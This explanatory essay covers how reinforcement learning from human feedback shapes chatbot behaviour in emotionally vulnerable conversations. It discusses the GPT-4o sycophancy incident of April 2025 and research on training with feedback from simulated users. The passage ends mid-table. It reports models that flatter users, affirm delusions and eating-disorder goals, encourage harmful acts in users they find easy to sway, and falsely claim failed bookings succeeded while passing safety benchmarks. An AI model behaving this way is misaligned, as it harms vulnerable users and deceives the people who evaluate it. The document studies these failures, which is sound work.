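# Whose feedback should train a model's behaviour in emotionally vulnerable conversations

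## How ratings become a model's behaviour, and who can give them

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgements of their replies. Someone marks a reply good or bad, or picks the better of two, and the developer then adjusts the model to write more of what people favoured. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down in advance what a good answer is, such as talking with someone who is distressed, lonely or in crisis. The choice of judge matters a great deal in these conversations, because the user, an outside reader and a psychiatrist may disagree about the same reply, and the user may judge it differently a month later.

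Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister held a birthday dinner without inviting her, that her sister has always despised her, and that she is going to stop speaking to the whole family. The model could agree that the sister was cruel and call cutting off the family a healthy choice (reply A). Or it could say that being left out by a sister hurts and that the woman's anger makes sense, then ask whether anything else could explain why she wasn't invited (reply B).

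Reply B starts with *emotional validation*, which means acknowledging that a person's feelings are understandable. Its question is *reframing*, which means offering another way to interpret the situation. Reply A contains *endorsement*, which means agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. Whether A is also *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) depends on facts the model does not have, such as whether the sister really is cruel. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, restrict the term to agreement with a false belief, and they note that other researchers extend it to emotional validation. Under that broader definition, B would be sycophantic too, and the term would no longer distinguish the two replies.

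Developers can use four kinds of feedback to judge which reply is better. *First-person feedback* is a judgement or reaction from the person seeking support, given during or just after the conversation. The woman might give a thumbs-up or a score when it ends, for example. *Third-party feedback* comes from a stranger without clinical training who reads the exchange and chooses the better reply. *Clinician feedback* comes from psychiatrists, psychologists or other health professionals, who may rate replies, write model answers or draw up scoring rules. *Delayed-outcome feedback* is a measure taken days or weeks after the conversation, such as how the woman is doing, what she decided or whether she regrets it.

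### From a rating to a policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, divides the method into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human preferences and fits a model of them, and then optimises the language model against that preference model. Lambert describes the method as one of several stages in current practice, alongside instruction tuning, which mostly teaches format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. No program can verify whether A or B was the right thing to write to the woman, so in her case training has to rely heavily on human preferences.

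The model picks its words partly at random, so the developer can sample several different replies to one message. Raters then compare the replies in pairs, score them on a scale, or give each one a thumbs up or down.

People cannot rate every reply that training requires, so the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which reply raters would prefer. It gives each reply a a single number, r. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

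P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two replies have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first. If the first reply's reward is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, the chance is 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the reward model takes text as input, it also applies what it learned to messages that no rater saw. If replies that take the user's side tend to win comparisons, taking the user's side will tend to raise the reward in other conversations too.

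The last step is to optimise the *policy*, meaning the trained model regarded as a rule for choosing replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a plain description: the model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights, among them correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. (Users' thumbs ratings were one of the signals behind a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days in April 2025.) Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For that set-up there is an exact formula for the ideal result, which Shapira and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

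new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β stands for optimisation pressure. The weaker the penalty, the larger β, and the more a small lead in reward is worth.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives the reward as 1/β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a constant. Substituting this into Bradley-Terry gives an objective for training directly on the comparisons. Training raises the probability of each winning reply relative to the losing one, measured against the starting model. Any bias in the comparisons also enters the policy through DPO.

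Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The model drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In an invented example, 30% of drafts endorse the user's account, and the reward model always scores those drafts slightly above the others. The user gets an endorsing reply 30% of the time when N is 1 and 94% of the time when N is 8. The size of the scoring gap doesn't affect these percentages, because the procedure uses only the ranking.

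### What more raters can and cannot remove

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = true benefit + systematic bias + random noise

The benefit is what the reply does for the user. Bias is error that raters of the same kind share, such as a liking for replies that take their side. Noise is error that differs from rater to rater, or from one evening to the next, and averages to zero.

In this example with invented numbers, reply A scores 5 out of 10 for how much good it does the woman, and reply B scores 6. People in her position add 2 points to a reply that agrees with them, as A does, so A's expected rating is 7 and B's is 6. Each rating also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points.

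| Raters per reply | Noise left in each average | Expected average for A | Expected average for B | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7 | 6 | 59% |
| 25 | 0.6 | 7 | 6 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 7 | 6 | 99% |

With one rater per reply, B wins by luck 41% of the time. With a hundred raters per reply, B wins about 1% of the time. The extra raters reduce the noise but not the 2 points of bias, which makes the wrong answer look certain.

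Extra raters may not remove the noise as fast as the table suggests, since they often share an employer, a set of instructions and a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they remove only as much noise as about 48 independent raters would. The correlation is an assumption, as nobody has measured it among RLHF annotators.

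The same paper traces a small rater bias through the rest of the training pipeline. Its central hypothesis is that annotators who work under sustained strain come to prefer replies that validate immediately and unconditionally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happened in any model's training, and they present their numbers as illustrations, but the algebra holds for any bias that raters share. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two replies, but a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points under strain. The overall preference then moves from 50% to 53%, which is a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

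Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12 × β). The paper doesn't specify β, the optimisation pressure, so the values used here are invented. If a policy wrote the two replies equally often before optimisation, it will write the favoured one 77% of the time with β at 10, and 92% of the time with β at 20. A three-point bias in the labels has then become a bias of 27 or 42 points in behaviour. These figures assume the ideal optimum, and real training may stop well short of it or go wrong in other ways.

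Shapira and colleagues proved the general case. Under ideal optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high reward among the replies the starting model would write (strictly, when it has a positive covariance with e^(β × r)). The optimiser magnifies a bias that the reward model learned from the raters. If the starting model almost never endorses the user's account, there is little for the optimiser to magnify.

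A simple majority of raters favouring agreement is also not enough to tilt the average reward towards it, because the tilt depends on the average of the log-odds. Nine comparisons that the agreeing reply wins by 55% to 45% weigh less than one that it loses by 90% to 10%. A few cases in which raters strongly dislike an agreeing reply can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly like one.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others, as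 the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence of how large the effect is in emotional conversations. A reward model can partly recognise the right answer to a trivia question, but nobody can look up whether the sister despises the woman. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. This has a similar problem because it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they concede that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

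### Reliability and validity

A natural check on a set of ratings is whether different raters give the same items the same scores. This is *inter-rater reliability*, and two statistics for it are common. Cohen's kappa applies when raters sort replies into categories, and it corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

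A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two raters each call 90% of replies acceptable, they will agree on 82% of them even if they pick which ones at random, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Raw agreement percentages therefore need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, but readers can't calculate kappa from that without knowing how often the clinicians chose each category.

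For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It has several versions, but it is basically the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or leftover error.

*Validity* is a separate matter: whether the ratings track the thing they are supposed to measure, in this case benefit to the user. Noise lowers reliability. Shared bias does not, and it can raise it. To see this, go back to noise with a standard deviation of 3, which is a variance of 9, and suppose that the true benefits of a batch of replies have a variance of 1. The ICC is then 1/10, or 0.10. Now let raters also share a liking for some replies over others that has nothing to do with benefit, with a variance of 4. The ICC rises to 5/14, or 0.36. The raters agree much more, and most of what they agree about is irrelevant.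 (These numbers are invented too.)

So a high kappa or ICC means that another panel recruited the same way would probably give similar scores. To learn whether the scores are right, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as what later happened to the woman and her sister.

### People who bring distress to a chatbot

Survey figures on the use of chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots this way, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that the share falls with age, from 20% of those aged 18 to 29, to 13% and 4% in the middle groups, and 2% of those 65 and over. At almost the same time, KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, asked a broader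 question about information or advice on mental health in the past year, and found 16% of adults and 28% of those under 30.

In 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. The same team's survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites figures of about 37% for adults in the United Kingdom and 28% for community members in one Australian study. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* quotes a review in which estimates for people who already use AI range from 3% to 70%, which is too wide a range to put much trust in any single figure.

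Users in greater distress seem more likely to turn to AI for mental health support. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI used it this way, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes the same pattern among college students, 18% of whom used AI for their mental health.

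In the KFF poll, 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice, 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. Both groups were judging their own experience, and their ratings alone cannot show whether the replies helped them or they just liked what they read. The ratings are also hard to check against anyone else's view, because 63.3% of the young users had told nobody about asking a chatbot, and only 42% of the adults who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional.

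In emotionally vulnerable conversations, the state that brings a person to the chatbot can also distort their rating of its replies. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is convinced that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A good reply has to contradict that belief, and the user may well give it a thumbs-down. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk were considering paid annotators, a fraction of whom might be in an altered state. When people in crisis rate their own conversations, that fraction is close to one, so there are almost no unaffected raters to offset the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from independent raters, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour replies that agree with it.

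An outside rater avoids that problem but lacks context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. A layperson or psychiatrist who sees only one exchange would miss those signs. The user knows far more of the background but gives only one side of it, and neither the model nor any rater hears from the sister.

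The worst outcomes are also rare among users as a whole. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the second group at 1.2 million people. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. If a change of style seriously harmed those 15 but raised the rating from each of the other 9,985 by a tenth of a point, the average rating would still rise by about 0.09, even if all 15 dropped their rating from 7 to 1.

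Searching for the rare cases introduces other errors. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for an uncommon disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. This gives raters enough dangerous cases to judge, but the sample does not resemble ordinary use.

Finally, some effects take weeks to show, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records the user's reaction in the first few seconds after a reply. *Emotional reliance* is attachment to or dependence on a model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. It can build up over many conversations, each of which the user might rate highly and a clinician might find harmless. Delayed-outcome feedback could detect it, but the developer would have to work out which of several hundred replies contributed.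 The developer would also have to reach the woman again a month later, and the people doing worst may be the least likely to answer.

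## The GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs ratings

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released and withdrew the April 2025 update, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two post-mortems. The second, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training and the checks in more detail.

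### The update and the checks on it

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

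Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that, before this update, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons of replies, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

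*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the April version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. A candidate called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

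The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The remaining check was the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it.

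The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI's own list of faults included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as reply A does with the woman whose sister left her out. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

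The version OpenAI restored also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a release from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why the A/B test missed the fault

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new training reward also came from thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was testing whether users liked a model it had just trained to please them.

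Suppose the update lowers the average benefit of replies by 1 point but makes users overrate them by 2 points more than before. Ratings rise by 1 point, so training pushes the model in that direction. The A/B test compares the old and new versions on the same kind of rating, so it shows the same 1-point gain however many users take part.

An A/B test can catch other faults, such as when a policy sometimes learns to write replies that get high scores from the reward model but annoy real people. HH passed because users in the test actually liked it.

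Return visits can't separate users who come back because ChatGPT helped from those who come back because of emotional reliance, so they are a less independent measure than they appear. The test was also a form of optimisation, because OpenAI tried several candidates and released the one users liked best. This amounts to best-of-N sampling with whole models instead of replies. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues more generally that a company which releases only the changes that improve retention is running a form of evolution, even if the changes are random. By that reasoning, a developer's models could still become more agreeable even if it dropped thumbs ratings from training.

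Test users had liked HH, so it is a bit puzzling that the public turned against it so fast. The loudest critics may have been unlike the average user. Or many of them may have been reading flattery aimed at someone else, or had baited the model to see what it would do. Someone who brings a real problem to ChatGPT may find the flattery harder to notice. OpenAI has not published data that would settle this.

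### How firm the diagnosis is

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part", and that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the sycophancy. Memory had also made it worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it more firmly, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

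OpenAI could test this by retraining the model without the thumbs reward, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much of the sycophancy disappeared. It could run the same test for memory and for the fresher data. The post-mortems contain no such experiment.

If GG, the March version, was already too sycophantic, the reward added in April cannot be the only cause. The older head-to-head comparisons, which are also first-person feedback, might explain GG's sycophancy, but that is a guess. The incident fits the theory that training on users' approval makes a model more agreeable, but it does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, said in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

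### Adding the scores up or setting a minimum

An invented example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one. The primary reward scores an agreeable reply 0.4 and a balanced reply 0.6. Users prefer the agreeable one and score the two replies 0.9 and 0.7. If the developer gives the users' score a weight of w and the primary reward the rest, the totals are:

agreeable = 0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.4 + 0.5w

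balanced = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.7 × w = 0.6 + 0.1w

| Weight on users' score | Agreeable reply | Balanced reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The agreeable reply scores higher once the weight on user feedback passes 0.5. A developer can pass that threshold by accident. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 0.6 and users' side-by-side comparisons have a weight of 0.4. The developer then adds thumbs ratings, also at 0.4, without changing the other two weights. The users' share of the total rises from 40% to 57%, so the agreeable reply scores higher if both user signals score the replies as above.

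The developer could instead count users' scores only for replies that score at least 0.5 on the primary reward. The agreeable reply scores 0.4, so the balanced reply wins no matter how much users like the agreeable one.

A threshold depends on the primary reward being accurate, though. If that reward mistakenly gave the agreeable reply 0.5, both replies would pass, and the agreeable one would then win on users' scores. Under a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2 on users' scores, the balanced reply would still score higher. Such mistakes are likely in conversations about a family quarrel, where the model has only one side of the story.

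OpenAI gives its reward signals weights, which suggests that it combines them in some kind of sum. After the incident, it committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, on testers' judgement if necessary, even when the A/B test results look good. That commitment works more like a threshold, though it applies at launch rather than in training.

### What became of "long-term user satisfaction"

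In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". There is little public evidence of how it did so. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no method or results. The only long-term measure it named was whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which has the weakness described above. It did not mention anything like hindsight feedback, in which someone judges a reply after seeing its consequences.

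OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a different remedy. In training GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, which the April test had not done. They are decent evidence that OpenAI reduced what it calls sycophancy, though the company does not explain how it assigned the scores. They did not measure whether users were better off a month later.

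But OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to attract more users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues reported that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI told them that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, but it did not say how heavily it weighted that feedback.

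### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026. The protesters preferred a model that OpenAI considered too sycophantic, and many of them were judging it on months of conversations. Their opinion was therefore closer than a thumbs-up to the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI had promised to weigh.

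*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. Many objected to losing the choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts for an audience.

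Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected far more posts (61,846 from 6,270 accounts, up to March 2026) and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. A post could count under two headings.

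Some defenders credit the model with saving their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. His account appears in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in To Vima. A former family therapist told the same reporters that the model had made her more confident, and that withdrawing it could lead to suicides. One user told Altman to take users' strong bonds with the model "as a measure of success".

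Critics see the bonds as part of the harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. A judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. We cannot tell from these cases what the thumbs reward did, because HH was public for only a few days and the complaints concern GPT-4o over a much longer period. OpenAI also disputes how far chatbots cause such crises rather than just being in use when they happen.

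The two sides disagree about how much weight to give devoted users' testimony. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, rejects in its title the complaint that newer models lost their empathy. It suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That may be true, but people would also defend a model that had really helped them, so their loyalty on its own is weak evidence either way.

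Counting the testimony doesn't help much, because people who died or remain delusional are unlikely to post about the harm, and people who benefited a little have no reason to join a campaign. OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But only subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

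OpenAI says the protesters' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes separate work with more than 170 mental health experts on replies to people in distress.

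## Models trained on the reactions of simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so we cannot tell from the GPT-4o incident what thumbs ratings do on their own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs ratings alone and measured how the models' behaviour changed. The ratings came from *simulated users*, language models that play the person seeking support and react to or score the replies.

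### Thumbs ratings from simulated users

Two of the four test environments resemble emotional support. In "therapy-talk", the user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence. In "action-advice", the user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The other two involve travel bookings and political questions.

The policy began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that behaved well in almost all of these conversations. In each round, it answered a batch of messages while another model played the user and scored the answers. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down. They updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from replies individually labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The updated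 policy answered the next batch.

Within a few rounds, the therapy-talk policy was encouraging users to give in, sometimes with practical tips. The action-advice policy learned to leave out the risks, and many more of its simulated users took the harmful action.

If the starting model almost never endorses a bad plan, one round of optimisation may have little effect, but repeated rounds can make such replies common. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 endorses a bad plan, and that each round multiplies the odds of such a reply by ten. The share is about 1% after one round, 50% after three and 99% after five.

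Williams and colleagues had built users who reward encouragement, so the policy predictably learned to encourage them. They argue only that some minority of real people might rate replies this way. Their more informative experiment mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, whom a harmful reply can win over, had a background that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rated replies sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the gameable users' background did not describe them as gullible.

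The formula for ideal optimisation (new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)) helps explain why so few users are enough. It applies to each message separately. Suppose the starting model encourages the user in 1% of replies, β is 10, and encouragement raises the reward by 1 with gameable users and lowers it by 1 with the rest. The ideal policy then encourages gameable users 99.6% of the time and the rest almost never. The proportion of gameable users does not affect this result. With fewer of them, the policy has fewer examples to learn from, but it can still learn to treat them differently as long as some cue in the conversation separates the two groups.

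When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these standard tests did not detect the change. An average rating across all users would also hide the problem, just as it hides the few people in crisis.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the policy looked safer than it was.

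The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This worked better, though no version of the filter was best in every environment. In therapy-talk, the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking environment, the unfiltered policy had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped those lies, but the policy began talking users out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

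Having the policy write out its reasoning before replying didn't help either. It almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

Further evidence is stronger for the general finding that training on user feedback can produce harmful behaviour than for the finding that models learn to target susceptible users. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real annotators about factual and coding questions. In the later GPT-4o incident, real users rewarded flattery, but the incident provided no evidence that the model singled out the most susceptible users. The obvious next step is to check thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, which Anthropic has for Claude.

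### An emotion score as the reward

Researchers who train models for emotional support have since replaced the simulated thumbs-up with a score for how the simulated user feels. The best-known example comes from Tencent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a simulator that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had built to test chatbots, and turned its score into a reward. RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, and it works like this:

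1. A language model invents a character with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. It also writes down in advance which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.
2. The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, replies to the character. Its instructions are to improve its "friend's" mood or bring the two of them closer.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, reasons about how the character would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
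4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message to fit that mood. The conversation runs for up to ten turns, and stops early if the score falls to zero.
5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more likely.

The word "verifiable" comes from mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer. In RLVER it means that a researcher can inspect the written reasoning that produces the score, but training does not check the score against a real person's feelings.

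Training raised the policy's average score on the simulator's own benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the policy's mathematical ability hardly changed. The benchmark was not fully independent of the training, a weakness it shared with OpenAI's A/B test. Its characters were new, but they came from the same simulator and had the same eight hidden intentions as the training characters.

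After training, the policy praised users more, showed more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", and still rarely gave advice. Their definition includes talking about oneself in a way that agrees with the user's view, which is closer to endorsement than to emotional validation.

The hidden intentions also make part of the reward depend on endorsing the user's view. Of the 500 training characters, 66 believed they had done nothing wrong and wanted the chatbot to agree. If the woman whose sister left her out were one of them, reply A would raise her score whether or not the sister was cruel. Another 66 characters wanted help to reflect on their own part in what happened, and reply B would suit them better. RLVER therefore rewards the policy for working out what each user hopes to hear and saying it, whether or not that is agreement. This is useful if the woman wants practical advice,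 but it is also how the therapy-talk policy learned to exploit gameable users.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulator, whose characters revealed less and responded well to 33% of supportive replies instead of 52%. Training on it produced worse policies. The best score on the ordinary benchmark fell from 79.2 to 66.4, and a policy that didn't reason before replying scored only 19.8. Even when tested on the demanding simulator, policies trained on it scored 44.7 at best, against 59.6 for those trained on the easier one. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs some replies to score better than others. If a guarded character rejects nearly every reply, the scores give little indication of what to improve.

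### The 2026 successors

RLVER bases its reward on how the conversation ends, which makes it hard to tell which reply helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, score each turn instead. Their simulator tracks three unmet needs: to be understood (x), to be comforted (y) and to feel able to act (z). The reward for a reply is the distance by which it moves the user towards having no unmet needs:

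reward = old distance − new distance, where distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

For example, a user with needs of 3, 4 and 0 starts at a distance of 5. A comforting reply that reduces the 4 to 0 brings the distance down to 3 and earns a reward of 2.

MICA raised the score of the same Qwen model by 42.5 points on EMPA, the test from which the researchers had built their training environment. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the gain was 1.3 points. When the researchers had two other models score the replies instead, the EMPA result changed by less than 3 points. This is good evidence that the result is reliable but little evidence that it is valid, because all three scoring models used the same definition of the user's needs.

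Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods with their own, CARE. For each turn, CARE writes a new scoring guide that sets how much understanding, comfort and encouragement to act count. The researchers trained the part that writes the guides on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared, so part of the reward again comes from people. The guides give most weight to comfort in early turns and more to understanding from about the eighth turn.

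The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. All the methods started from the same Qwen model. RLVER's simulator came from the SentientBench benchmark. In the last column, 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology picked the best of three replies without knowing which model wrote them.

| Model | SentientBench | EMPA | EQ-Bench 3 | Annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
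| Starting model | 9.1 | 15.4 | 42.5 | not compared |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 23.9% |
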